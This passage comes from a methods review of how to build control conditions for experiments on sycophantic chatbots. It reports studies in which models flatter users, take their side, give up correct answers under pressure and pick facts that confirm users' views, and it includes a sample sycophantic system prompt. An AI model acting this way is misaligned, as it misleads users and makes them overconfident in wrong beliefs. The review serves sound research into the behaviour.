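Cheng and colleagues used this design in two experiments with written scenarios. For study 2a, they chose four Reddit posts about family and household disputes in which the top comment blamed the post's writer but GPT-4o did not. According to their preprint, they used GPT-4o's own answers as the sycophantic versions. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to reach the opposite verdict, using the top comment's arguments but keeping the original answer's style. Finally, it rewrote both versions in the tone of a close friend without changing their content, which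 made four replies to each post and 16 in all.

Rewriting a finished reply gives more control over style than asking for two fresh ones, but a sample shows that the rewritten replies still differed in more than style. In one post, the writer shares news of a six-week pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after a sister-in-law's miscarriage. The machine-like critical reply says "You are in the wrong" and suggests that such insensitivity may be why the sister-in-law isn't close to the family. The friendly critical reply leaves out that suggestion, says "I do think you were in the wrong this time around", grants that the writer probably meant no harm, and ends with a heart. Making the tone friendlier therefore also softened the verdict. The measured effect of changing the verdict also includes the effect of the new arguments that came with it.

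In study 2a, 804 people each imagined they had written one post and read one of the four replies. They then wrote to the other person in the dispute and answered questions about themselves and the AI. The table gives the effect of the approving verdict in each style, calculated by adding the interaction to the first coefficient as in the equation above. The trust scale ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

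| Effect of approval on | Machine-like style | Friendly style |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +2.00 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.55 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.22 |
| Willingness to use the AI again | +0.83 | +0.26 |
| Moral trust in the AI | +0.61 | −0.02 |

Style made almost no difference to how people judged the quarrel. Neither style nor its interaction with the verdict had a significant effect on rightness or repair, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing an AI's style is unlikely to work as a remedy. Style did affect people's moral trust in the AI, which averages six ratings, such as whether the AI is truthful, genuine and considerate. Approval raised moral trust by 0.61 points when replies were machine-like and not at all when they were friendly. This interaction between style and approval was the only one that remained significant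 after a correction for testing several outcomes. The article in *Science* gives its size as −0.57, but the preprint gives −0.63 for moral trust and −0.57 for willingness to use the AI again.

The lack of an effect on judgments in study 2a is not conclusive. The 95% interval for the interaction on repair runs from −0.65 to 0.22, a modest range compared with the verdict's 1.34-point effect. But in the live chats, the verdict changed willingness to repair by only 0.49 points, and study 2a doesn't rule out a difference between styles as large as that effect.

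People may also respond to style differently in a conversation. Participants in study 2a read a single message about someone else's quarrel. In a live chat, a friendly model has eight turns to build rapport, and it may draw out more of the story, which would change what it responds to. The live-chat experiment did not test the effect of style, because both of its system prompts specified a "polite, respectful, and empathic tone", including the one instructing the model to regard the user's actions as morally unacceptable.

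Study 2b independently varied the verdict and the supposed source of the advice. Its 801 participants read the machine-like replies from study 2a, all written by AI, but the experimenters told some participants that a person had written them. Approval raised feelings of being in the right by 1.55 points and lowered willingness to repair by 1.04, and the supposed source did not detectably change either effect. The human label raised moral trust in the adviser by 1.09 points and willingness to return by 0.67. In both experiments, people's judgments of their own conduct depended on the verdict, while their opinions of the adviser also depended on how it was presented. Matching warmth therefore matters most in trials that measure trust, liking or intention to return.

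### Agreement and compliments in live chat

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) varied stance and demeanour independently in real conversations. The researchers recruited 250 Americans to discuss self-driving cars, a topic on which opinions in a pretest were split almost evenly, with one of four versions of GPT-4o. They analysed the answers of the 224 who passed their quality checks. Every version opened with a balanced overview, asked for the participant's view, and drew on the same collection of facts about the cars. The adaptive versions then gave only arguments for the participant's view, while the consistent versions kept presenting both sides. The complimentary versions were prompted to be warm and give praise, and the neutral versions to be professional and do neither. The chats lasted 5.8 minutes on average.

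Participants rated the model on seven-point scales for several kinds of trust and for perceived authenticity. For authenticity, they rated whether its messages seemed artificial, insincere or a pretence to please users, and higher scores mean the model seemed more genuine.

| Perceived authenticity | Complimentary | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts to the user's view | 3.55 | 4.09 |
| Presents both sides | 4.03 | 3.71 |
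| Effect of adapting | −0.48 | +0.38 |

The main effect of stance on perceived authenticity is close to zero (p = 0.81) because two opposite effects cancel out. Agreement lowered the perceived authenticity of a complimentary model by 0.48 and raised that of a neutral one by 0.38, an interaction of −0.86 (p = 0.033). An experimenter who compared only the complimentary, adaptive model (3.55) with the neutral, balanced one (3.71) would have concluded that sycophancy makes little difference to authenticity.

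Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one pleasant signal at face value but grow suspicious when they get two together. Their evidence that this affects trust comes from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, in this case how authentic the model seemed. The estimated effect of adapting to the user's view on trust in the model's competence, through authenticity, was 0.16 points lower in the complimentary condition than in the neutral one (95% interval −0.37 to −0.01). However, the experiment did not randomise authenticity, and people may call a model genuine because they already trust it.

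Stance and demeanour also had separate effects. People felt less irritated and argumentative with the adaptive model than with the balanced one (2.09 against 2.75). The complimentary model gave people a stronger sense of talking to someone (4.10 against 3.56). Attitudes to self-driving cars did not change overall.

The experiment has weaknesses that matter to anyone who copies it. The complimentary prompt offered "You're absolutely right!" as a sample phrase, even for the model that was supposed to present both sides, so the praise included some agreement. The neutral prompt also made the model more formal, as Sun and Wang acknowledge. Participants' ratings of how warm, friendly and complimentary the model was, along with similar traits, averaged 4.97 for the complimentary version and 4.81 for the neutral one, a tiny gap for two prompts meant to contrast as strongly as possible. The standard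 errors reported for those means imply a much weaker result than the reported p = 0.012, so one of the figures may be a misprint.

Even so, the interaction matches the one in study 2a. In both experiments, agreement improved people's impression of a plain-spoken model but either did not change or worsened their impression of a friendly one. The pattern held even though one experiment used single written replies, the other used live chat, and the topics had little in common. Anyone who reports that sycophancy raises trust should therefore say how warm the models were.

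### How perceived sycophancy relates to perceived warmth

The factorial experiments manipulate what a model does, while questionnaires can show which of those behaviours people notice together. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, 877 people in three samples read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The scale's final eight items form three facets: uncritical agreement (supporting the user's viewpoint without disagreeing or questioning assumptions), obsequiousness (excessive flattery, eagerness to please and trying to get into the user's good graces), and excitement (enthusiasm about the conversation).

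In the second and third samples, the chatbot was prompted either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. The table shows the differences between the two versions on the five-point scale, then the correlations of each facet with perceived empathy and trust. Each cell gives the result for the second sample, then the third.

| Facet | Agreeing minus challenging chatbot | Correlation with empathy | Correlation with trust |
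|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 1.76, 1.19 | 0.34, 0.34 | −0.01, 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | 1.65, 1.27 | 0.09, −0.06 | −0.26, −0.34 |
| Excitement | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.24, 0.25 |

The prompts changed all three facets at once, but the correlations suggest that the facets can vary separately. Readers who saw a lot of flattery did not see more empathy, so a control could drop the flattery without seeming unfeeling. Enthusiasm correlated positively with both empathy and trust, so it is a likely confound if the control is less enthusiastic.

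Agreement is harder to separate from warmth, because raters who saw more agreement also saw more empathy. Part of that correlation may come from the prompts. It was calculated across two chatbots, one prompted to agree and flatter and the other to challenge people, and they could also have differed in kindness. The raters only read the conversations, and *The Social Sycophancy Scale* points out that the person being flattered may notice the flattery less.

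Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, treat sycophancy as a matter of degree. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write replies to work and personal conflicts at five levels:

| Level | Tone | Stance towards the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Corrective, challenging | Questions or criticises it |
| Neutral | Restrained, impersonal | Neither supports nor opposes it |
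| Affirmative | Polite, mildly warm | Validates it to a limited extent |
| Sycophantic | Strongly approving, praising | Sides with it and reinforces it |
| Hyper-sycophantic | Effusive, deferential | Endorses it fully and glorifies it |

About a thousand people rated the replies, half of them reading about work and half about personal life. Perceived sycophancy rose with the level, most sharply between the affirmative and sycophantic replies. Perceived warmth, however, was lowest for critical replies, peaked at the affirmative level and then fell in most conditions, though in conflicts in personal relationships it rose again for the most effusive replies. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or affirmative replies and lower at both ends.

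A less sycophantic control can seem warmer than the sycophantic model, and an experimenter who worries only about a cold control might miss this. The difference in warmth also depends on where the two models fall on the scale, since a neutral control and an affirmative one would differ from the same sycophantic model by different amounts.

### Polite without being agreeable

Tone and stance change together at every step of Yu and Rau's framework, so its ratings can't show what either does alone. The framework also leaves out a combination that many trials need in a control, the tone of an affirmative reply with the stance of a neutral one. A model with that combination might write to the man who cancelled dinner: "It sounds as though you were worn out by the evening. Your sister had already cooked when you cancelled, so she may have felt that her effort went to waste. Would it help to think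 through what to say to her?" The reply is kind about his tiredness and doesn't judge whether he was right to cancel.

Small changes of wording can undo this. If the first sentence became "It's completely understandable that you stayed home", the model would have approved of his choice while sounding merely polite. GPT-4o's sycophantic reply about the pregnancy announcement likewise calls the wish to share the news "understandable". Similarly, Cheng and colleagues say they had no neutral arm because people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. Instructions for a polite control should therefore allow the model to acknowledge feelings, thank the user and offer help, but rule out approving phrases about the action in dispute.

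Experimenters may not need to add much warmth. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), about 200 people used either a warm chatbot or a neutral one. Those who used the warm one rated its warmth 5.66, and those who used the neutral one rated it 4.78, which is still above the middle of the scale. A chatbot already seems fairly friendly without special instructions, which may be why Sun and Wang's neutral condition scored so close to their complimentary one. Creating the plain conditions of a factorial design therefore takes deliberate effort, and the resulting chatbots will be less like the assistants people use.

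Participants' warmth ratings are a poor basis for matching the two models, because agreement may itself make a model seem warm. Suppose that agreement raises participants' certainty by 4 points, and that 1 of those points comes from their feeling that the chatbot is fond of them. If an experimenter adds friendly phrases to the control until both models receive the same warmth ratings, the measured difference could fall to 3 points, and the control's wording would be friendlier than the sycophantic model's. That difference would exclude the effect agreement has by making the model seem fond of the user. To measure the full effect of agreement, the experimenter should match the friendliness of the wording and record participants' warmth ratings as an outcome.

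## How can information, helpfulness and fluency be held equal?

Two models with the same friendly tone can still tell people different things. When the man who cancelled dinner says he was in the right, a sycophantic model can agree and stop there. A model that withholds agreement has to say something else. It may describe his sister's evening, list points on each side, qualify its statements or ask questions. Ibrahim and colleagues, for instance, instructed their neutral model to present multiple perspectives. A control therefore tends to give more facts and counterarguments, write longer replies and hedge more, and any of these differences could change people's minds by itself.

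### What the extra content does by itself

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on political issues, and chose each model's strategy at random. Telling models to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for simply telling them to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. At that rate, ten extra counterarguments from a control would move people by 3 points, about as much as some published effects of sycophancy. The rate is only a correlation, though, and a neutral control would probably have less effect per claim because these models were trying to persuade.

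Longer replies usually contain more claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) limited some AI persuaders to about 55 words per message, while unrestricted ones wrote 294. The restricted models were 4.2 points less persuasive and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants also felt less understood by them and enjoyed the conversation less, by 6 to 7 points out of 100. In a statistical model that included both word count and number of claims, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. But the restricted models also waited about 92 seconds before each reply, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length.

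*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people had less confidence in a model's answer when the explanation included "I am not sure". Longer explanations raised their confidence but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that people adopted a model's answer more often when it came with an explanation, whether or not the answer was correct. A control model that writes long, hedged replies could therefore raise people's confidence through length while lowering it through hedging.

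### One-sided facts and validation

Sycophantic replies contain information as well, and they tend to select it to suit the user. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested how much of the effect of sycophancy comes from this selection. They ran three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people in total. PsyPost gives the designs:

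| Experiment | People | Models | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,083 | GPT-4o | Sycophantic, disagreeable, unprompted, off-topic |
| 2 | 1,019 | GPT-5 | Sycophantic, disagreeable, unprompted, off-topic |
| 3 | 1,183 | GPT-5, Claude, Gemini | Sycophantic and disagreeable, each with or without facts; off-topic |

Participants rated their attitude and their certainty before and after a short chat. Sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme (further from the middle of the scale) and made people more certain of them. Disagreeable chatbots did the reverse. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports the size of these effects from an early version of the preprint. The sycophantic chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 points and certainty by 4.04, while the disagreeable one lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the off-topic chat. The two chatbots therefore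 left people about 5 points apart in extremity, and the disagreeable one accounted for nearly half of that gap.

The third experiment, which Ye and colleagues describe, separated facts from validation. Some sycophantic chatbots supplied facts that supported the participant's view, and others only validated it. Some disagreeable chatbots supplied opposing facts, and others only disagreed. The sycophantic chatbot left people more extreme than the disagreeable one when both supplied facts, but their effects on extremity were not detectably different when neither did. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drove both extremity and certainty, while validation drove enjoyment.

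Bare validation may still have a small effect on beliefs. If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 237 people, and the 95% interval around a simple difference between two groups would extend about 0.18 standard deviations on either side. Adjusting for people's initial attitudes would narrow it. A stronger test of the conclusion is whether stance and facts interact. A significant difference in one pair of groups and none in the other does not by itself establish an interaction.

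The result makes the choice of facts the most important decision in building a control for a study of beliefs. If sycophancy is agreement beyond what the case warrants, it includes picking facts because they suit the user, but not the number of facts, their difficulty or how clearly the model explains them. An experimenter can therefore match the models on these features while letting the choice of facts differ. If both models gave everyone the same facts, the trial would measure only the effect of validation. That is reasonable to study, but the effect on beliefs could be close to zero even when ordinary sycophancy changes them.

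### True examples chosen to suit the user

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how a one-sided selection can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. They adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960, in which a player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule behind them. Many people guess something like "even numbers that go up by two", test it with a set such as 8-10-12, and grow more confident when the set fits. In Batista and Griffiths's version, the rule is that all three numbers are even. Every set that fits the narrower guess also fits this rule, so players can discover their mistake only by testing a set that fits the rule but not their guess, such as 14-2-40.

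Now let a chatbot supply the sets. Write h for a possible rule, d₀ for the first set and p(h | d₀) for the player's belief in h after seeing it. The player names a rule, with a probability equal to his belief in it, and the chatbot draws the next set, d₁, from the sets that fit the rule he named. He takes d₁ as independent evidence and updates his beliefs correctly on that assumption. Averaged over all the rules he might have named and all the sets he might have received, his new belief is

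E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

On average, players end up no closer to the truth than when they began. Each player still becomes more confident, because repeated examples drawn from one rule keep favouring that rule.

A small invented case shows how both can happen. Suppose that players think "any even numbers" and "even numbers going up by two" equally likely, and that one in ten sets of even numbers happens to go up by two. Half of them name the narrow rule and receive a set such as 8-10-12. Their belief in the narrow rule rises from 50% to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. The other half name the true rule and receive any even numbers. Nine times in ten the set rules out the narrow rule, and one time in ten it raises belief in it to 91%. The average belief in the narrow rule is

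½ × 91% + ½ × (1/10 × 91% + 9/10 × 0%) = 50%.

If the chatbot had ignored the guesses and drawn every set from the true rule, average belief in the narrow rule would have fallen to 9%.

Batista and Griffiths then tested 557 people with GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, participants saw a set, stated the rule they had in mind and rated how likely it was to be right. The table shows what share of the 504 people who gave a usable final answer found the rule.

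| Chatbot | Sets shown after the first | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Even numbers that broke the participant's rule | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction about sets, but told to validate and praise | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Even numbers that fitted the participant's rule | 8.4% |
| Default | No instruction about how to choose sets | 5.9% |

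People in the random arm found the rule five times as often as people using the default chatbot, a gap of 23.6 percentage points (95% interval 13.2 to 34.0). Confidence rose by 9.5 points out of 100 with the confirming chatbot and by 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 with the random sets, although more people in the random arm left before their last rating. The differences among the arms with low discovery rates are less certain. The gap between the confirming and disconfirming arms could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Batista and Griffiths claim that the confirming and default arms were equivalent, but they used a margin of 11.9 percentage points, which is twice the default arm's discovery rate.

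The agreeable arm is the most useful comparison for someone building a control. It added enthusiasm and praise to the chatbot without specifying how to choose examples, and people found the rule no less often than with the default. The 5.9-point advantage amounts to about six people and may be chance, but nothing here suggests that praise kept people from finding the rule. An experimenter who made a control by removing an assistant's enthusiasm might therefore leave in place the harmful behavior, which is choosing examples to suit the user. This inference is tentative because no arm tested exactly that model, and a number puzzle doesn't involve loyalties as a family quarrel does.

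The disconfirming arm suggests that making a chatbot oppose the user is a poor way to remove sycophancy, because what that chatbot showed still depended on the participant's guess. Only in the random arm did it not depend on the guess, much as a control that passes the reversal test gives the same account whichever side the user takes.

Checking that both models tell the truth is not enough, since all the confirming chatbot's examples were valid. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates the same difficulty over 100 rounds of conversation. In each round, a user states an opinion and the chatbot reports one of two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. A chatbot that could report only true facts, but chose the more flattering of the two, made fewer simulated users nearly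 certain of a false belief than one that could also invent facts, but more than an impartial chatbot did.

### Which differences are consequences of sycophancy?

An experimenter who tried to match every property of the replies would remove some of the effect of sycophancy along with the confounds. A causal diagram helps to tell them apart. Put the experimenter's instructions on the left and the participant's certainty on the right, and draw an arrow from each cause to whatever it changes. The instructions can affect certainty along several routes:

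- instructions → sycophancy → certainty
- instructions → sycophancy → factual errors → certainty
- instructions → length → certainty

Response length can affect users independently of sycophancy, so it is a confound and the experimenter should control for it. Factual errors can be a consequence of sycophancy, as when a model gives up a correct answer because the user disputes it. The total effect of sycophancy includes the effect of these errors, while a direct effect excludes it by holding the number of errors fixed.

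Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, give an example of sycophancy affecting accuracy. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with a system prompt for an objective persona, with prompts for two sycophantic personas, and with no persona prompt. The four versions scored almost the same on general-knowledge questions that included no user opinion. Their scores diverged on another test, in which a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong or alternative answer.

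| Version | Correct, no user opinion | Correct after repeated pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| No persona prompt | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The columns come from different sets of questions, so scores can be compared only within a column. The prompts left general knowledge almost unchanged, and the experimenters intended the large gap under pressure. Suppose sycophancy raises people's certainty in a wrong answer by 6 points, 2 through approving language and 4 through false statements. A trial that used only questions on which the sycophantic model stayed accurate would find only the 2 points from approving language.

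A model often makes both kinds of error. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* separates them by asking each model every question twice, once plainly and once with a wrong answer that the user claims to believe. Questions that a model gets wrong both times don't affect the difference between its two error rates. The invented error rates below show how to apply this method to a pair of models.

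| Error rate (invented) | No stated belief | User states a wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic model | 20% | 50% |
| Control | 15% | 20% |

When users state a wrong belief, the models' error rates differ by 30 percentage points. Five of those points are present even when users express no opinion, and the experimenter should try to remove them. The other 25, (50 − 20) − (20 − 15), come from how the models respond to the user's stated belief, so removing them would weaken the treatment.

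Length is harder to classify. If only the control is told to explain its reasoning, its extra length is a confound. But agreement may also take fewer words than disagreement, in which case the sycophantic model's shorter replies result from sycophancy itself. Experimenters studying how agreement affects people will usually hold length fixed anyway, and should then describe the result as an effect at equal length.

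### Ways of matching, and what they cost

For public topics, an experimenter can write one set of facts and require both models to use it. Sun and Wang did this with self-driving cars, but their adaptive chatbots could select the facts that suited the participant. A shared set equalises the facts available to the models but still allows sycophantic selection. Requiring both models to present every fact equalises the evidence, but it removes the selective use of facts, which mattered most for extremity in Rathje and colleagues' third experiment. A compromise is to fix the number of facts per conversation and let the selection vary. Experimenters can check the number automatically, since GPT-4o's counts of checkable claims correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

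No such pool exists for private quarrels, because the user supplies most of the facts. The experimenter can instead require both models to include the same kinds of content, such as one mention of the other person's likely point of view and one suggestion. This makes the sycophantic model less realistic, since real ones often omit the other person's point of view. If that omission is part of the effect under study, the experimenter should let the sycophantic model make it.

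**Length.** Asking for a certain number of words is unreliable. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some models regularly exceeded the length they were given and others fell short. The researchers responded by changing the request every day. If E is the desired average length, M the model's average so far and p the share of the sample already collected, the next day's request is

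ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p).

Suppose the goal is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the sample. The requested length then becomes (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. This method brought the restricted models to an average of 55 words per message, close to the human debaters' 54.

This equalises only averages over the whole trial, so individual conversations can still differ a good deal, and participants who arrive early may get longer replies than those who arrive late. Experimenters who use it should assign people to every arm on every day. They should count claims as well as words, because a word limit can remove the information that made the control useful, and a minimum length can lead the sycophantic model to add more praise.

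**Format and fluency.** Bullet points, headings and paragraph breaks are easy to standardise by giving both arms the same instructions. Fluency, meaning how smoothly and grammatically a reply reads, is easiest to match by using the same underlying model. Any later processing should also apply to both arms. If a second model edits the control's replies to remove approving phrases, it should edit the sycophantic replies too, with instructions to leave the approval in. Otherwise only the control's replies would have the smoother prose and the longer wait. Hedging needs more care, because a confident tone about a doubtful claim can itself be sycophantic, and a control that copied that tone would overstate its case in the other direction.

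Cheng and colleagues rewrote finished replies to reverse the verdict, which also introduced new arguments. In a live experiment, both versions could instead start from the same neutral draft. One model would write this draft from the facts of the user's quarrel, without seeing the user's opinion. A second would turn it into either a sycophantic or a control reply, keeping its facts, order and approximate length. This gives close control over the opening reply but less over later ones, because people answer the two versions differently and the later drafts no longer have the same starting point. The method also takes two model calls per reply, and removing a user's opinion from a story is difficult when the story is slanted throughout.

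Experimenters can record the length, number of claims and reading difficulty of every reply and adjust for them statistically afterwards. This adds little work during the trial but can introduce a bias. Suppose the sycophantic model writes briefly unless the user is talkative, and the control writes at length unless the user is curt. Among conversations with medium-length replies, the sycophantic arm will then contain mostly talkative people and the control arm mostly curt ones. If curt people start out surer of themselves, adjusting for length will make sycophancy look less influential than it is.

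A factorial design with a short and a long version of each model avoids this. It needs a larger trial, so it is mainly worth running for the one or two features that proved hard to match in earlier testing.

### Equal help and equal ratings of help

Users can rate two equally useful models differently. In one of Naveed and Fain's experiments, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they rated the objective persona lower than the unprompted model, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. In another experiment, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them after feedback from one of the versions. A language model graded the emails from 0 to 5, with no information about which version each person had used. After adjustment for the quality of the first drafts, final emails revised with feedback from the objective persona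 scored 0.03 points higher than those revised with feedback from the unprompted model (95% interval −0.13 to 0.18).

The ratings and the grades come from different tasks and different people, and the emails may have been too easy to reveal a difference. Naveed and Fain also point out that their prompts did not separate agreement from tone. Still, the results do not suggest that a model with lower ratings gave worse help. Judgments of bias also follow agreement. Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side.

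Perceived helpfulness, like perceived warmth, is therefore better treated as an outcome than as a quality to match, since the easiest way to raise it may be to make the control agree more. It is safer to match the models on what their replies contain, such as whether they answer the question and offer a practical next step. For the man who cancelled dinner, both models could suggest something to say to his sister, and raters outside the quarrel could judge whether he could use it.

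## How well does a system prompt isolate the trait?

Most experimenters make the sycophantic model and its control by giving one model two different system prompts. This costs almost nothing and works on the strongest commercial models, whose weights outsiders cannot download or change. Other researchers can read the prompts and repeat the experiment. Both versions also use the same weights, so they start with the same knowledge and command of English.

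Even with the same weights, changing the system prompt can alter a model's behavior in ways the experimenter did not intend. The probability of each token in a reply depends on the weights and all the text so far, including the system prompt. Models have no separate setting for agreement, so an instruction about the user's view can also change the length, vocabulary and caution of the reply. These differences can build up over a conversation because the model reads its earlier replies before writing the next one.

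*Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much instructing a model to adopt one style changes its other styles. Eight models answered the same opening messages with and without an instruction to adopt one of 13 styles, such as friendly or professional. A language model judged which reply in each pair showed more of each style. On the 12 styles an instruction didn't name, win rates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points from the 50% expected if the instruction changed only the style it named. In everyday conversations, asking for friendliness made six of the eight models noticeably less professional. Adding an instruction to correct a side effect, as in "friendly but professional", moved the affected style 28.5 points in the intended direction but weakened the original style by 13.5 points.

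### One model, three chatbots

Ibrahim and colleagues have made the most careful use of prompting so far in research on sycophancy. Between January and April 2026, they ran five studies with a total of 3,075 people, using the same version of GPT-4o throughout. Their three chatbots shared instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, and the full prompts are in the paper's supplement. The sycophantic chatbot had a single system prompt with instructions to agree with and support the user's views.

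The other two chatbots needed more than a prompt. The neutral one had no instructions about stance, but language models tend to be sycophantic by default, so a second model call removed any validating language from its drafts. This editing step, which the sycophantic replies did not go through, could also have made the neutral replies shorter, plainer or slower to arrive. The challenging chatbot combined the neutral system prompt with a hidden, made-up exchange in which a user asks the model to point out contradictions and flaws in their reasoning.

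Ibrahim and colleagues checked the chatbots by running benchmarks before the studies, having an LLM judge look for particular sycophantic behaviours in a sample of the conversations, and asking participants in the three-week study to rate how much their chatbot had validated and challenged them. All three checks indicated that the chatbots behaved as intended. But they mostly test whether the target trait differed, and chatbots that differ greatly in validation could also differ greatly in something else. The participants' ratings were also summarised as validation minus challenge, so a chatbot rated 6 for validation and 5 for challenge gets the same score as one rated 2 and 1.

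Study 2 gives the best evidence about properties other than sycophancy. Its 391 participants discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot and rated the support they received. The sycophantic chatbot scored 0.73 standard deviations higher on esteem support (validation and recognition of strengths), 0.54 higher on emotional support and 0.39 higher on giving certainty. The difference in informational support (practical advice and new perspectives) was 0.07 standard deviations and not statistically significant (p = 0.5).

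That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the two chatbots were equally informative. With about 195 people in each group, the 95% interval around 0.07 runs from roughly −0.13 to 0.27, so the data are compatible with no difference but also with a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, which is larger than the main effects in the three-week study. Showing that they were equally informative would require an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. Participants' ratings also can't reflect omissions they didn't notice.

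Sycophancy could have caused the gap in emotional support, since agreement can feel like care, or the second model call may have removed kind words along with approving ones. Raters could distinguish between these explanations by comparing the warmth of the wording.

In the three-week study, 1,364 people were in one of the three chatbot groups or a no-AI control. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. Compared with the neutral group, people in the sycophantic group came 0.37 points closer on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) to preferring their chatbot's advice to that of friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 against the neutral group's 5.70. They did not detectably spend less time with others or become less open to being wrong.

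One result depended on the choice of control. People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but not detectably more certain than those who used the neutral one. Being challenged may therefore account for much of the difference between the first two groups.

A separate study with 1,099 people found that, after one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral one did. Condemnation may therefore explain part of the drop in willingness to make amends that Cheng and colleagues found, although blame is a different outcome. In the three-week study, however, a content analysis found that the sycophantic chatbot's suggestions were less prosocial and more self-focused.

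### A pair of prompts, line by line

Conlon and Schwardmann changed a single instruction, which is a good model for writing a pair of prompts. In the invented pair below, for a trial about quarrels, both versions begin with the same five lines:

1. The user will describe a disagreement from their own life. Help them think it through.
2. Be friendly. If the user mentions a feeling, acknowledge it in a few words.
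3. Write about 90 words in two paragraphs, without lists or headings.
4. Include one point about how the other person may see things and one practical suggestion.
5. Sound as sure or unsure about the facts as the user's account allows.

Only the sixth line differs:

- **Sycophantic:** Treat the question of who was right as settled in the user's favour, and make this clear in every reply.
- **Control:** Treat the question of who was right as open, and leave it open in every reply.

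**Line 1** gives both models the same job. Calling the control "an impartial mediator" or "an expert counsellor" would change more than its stance. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports that expert roles made replies longer, more cautious and less direct. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) treats such extra length as part of the role's effect, but in a trial of sycophancy, extra length caused by the word "expert" is a confound.

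**Line 2** gives both models the same instruction about warmth. It mentions feelings because a control that withholds agreement may otherwise ignore them. It avoids the word "supportive", which could mean kindness or taking the user's side. Even "friendly" may have different effects next to different instructions about stance. The LessWrong post *emergent sycophancy* reports that prompting a model to add a compliment also affected the rest of its reply.

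**Line 3** sets the response length, and the word count should suit the model. Cho and colleagues let each model answer each message five times without a style instruction or length limit, then put the average word count into both prompts. An experimenter can do the same with typical opening messages from a pilot. Adding "be concise" to only one prompt would make length differ between the arms.

**Line 4** keeps the content similar across the two conditions. If only the control prompt included "Present several perspectives", the control's responses would also contain extra arguments. An experimenter who considers leaving out the other person to be part of sycophancy should delete the first half of the line from both prompts.

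**Line 5** concerns confidence. Telling the control to "be objective" might make it hedge, and telling it to "be honest" might make it blunt. Telling the sycophantic model to make the user "feel confident" could make it not only agree more but also state doubtful facts more firmly.

Line 6 contains the treatment. Given the control's version, some models will announce in every reply that they can't say who was right. If that happens in a pilot, the line should tell the model to leave the question open without drawing attention to it. This version makes the control neutral. For a control that agrees with the user as far as the case warrants, the line could read, "Decide who was right from the events described, whatever the user thinks."

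### Controls that overdo it

A prompt that asks for less sycophancy without protecting other traits can also make a model worse at acknowledging the user's feelings and circumstances. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models with a simulated user who applied gentle, persistent pressure over five replies. An LLM judge scored sycophancy separately from failures to acknowledge the user's feelings and circumstances accurately. A long prompt that put accuracy first lowered sycophancy in every model, by 24 to 57 percentage points, but acknowledgment failures also rose in every model, significantly in five. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy fell from 64% of the relevant conversations to 7%, while acknowledgment failures rose from 5.5% to 42%. About half of the acknowledgment failures under that prompt were severe.

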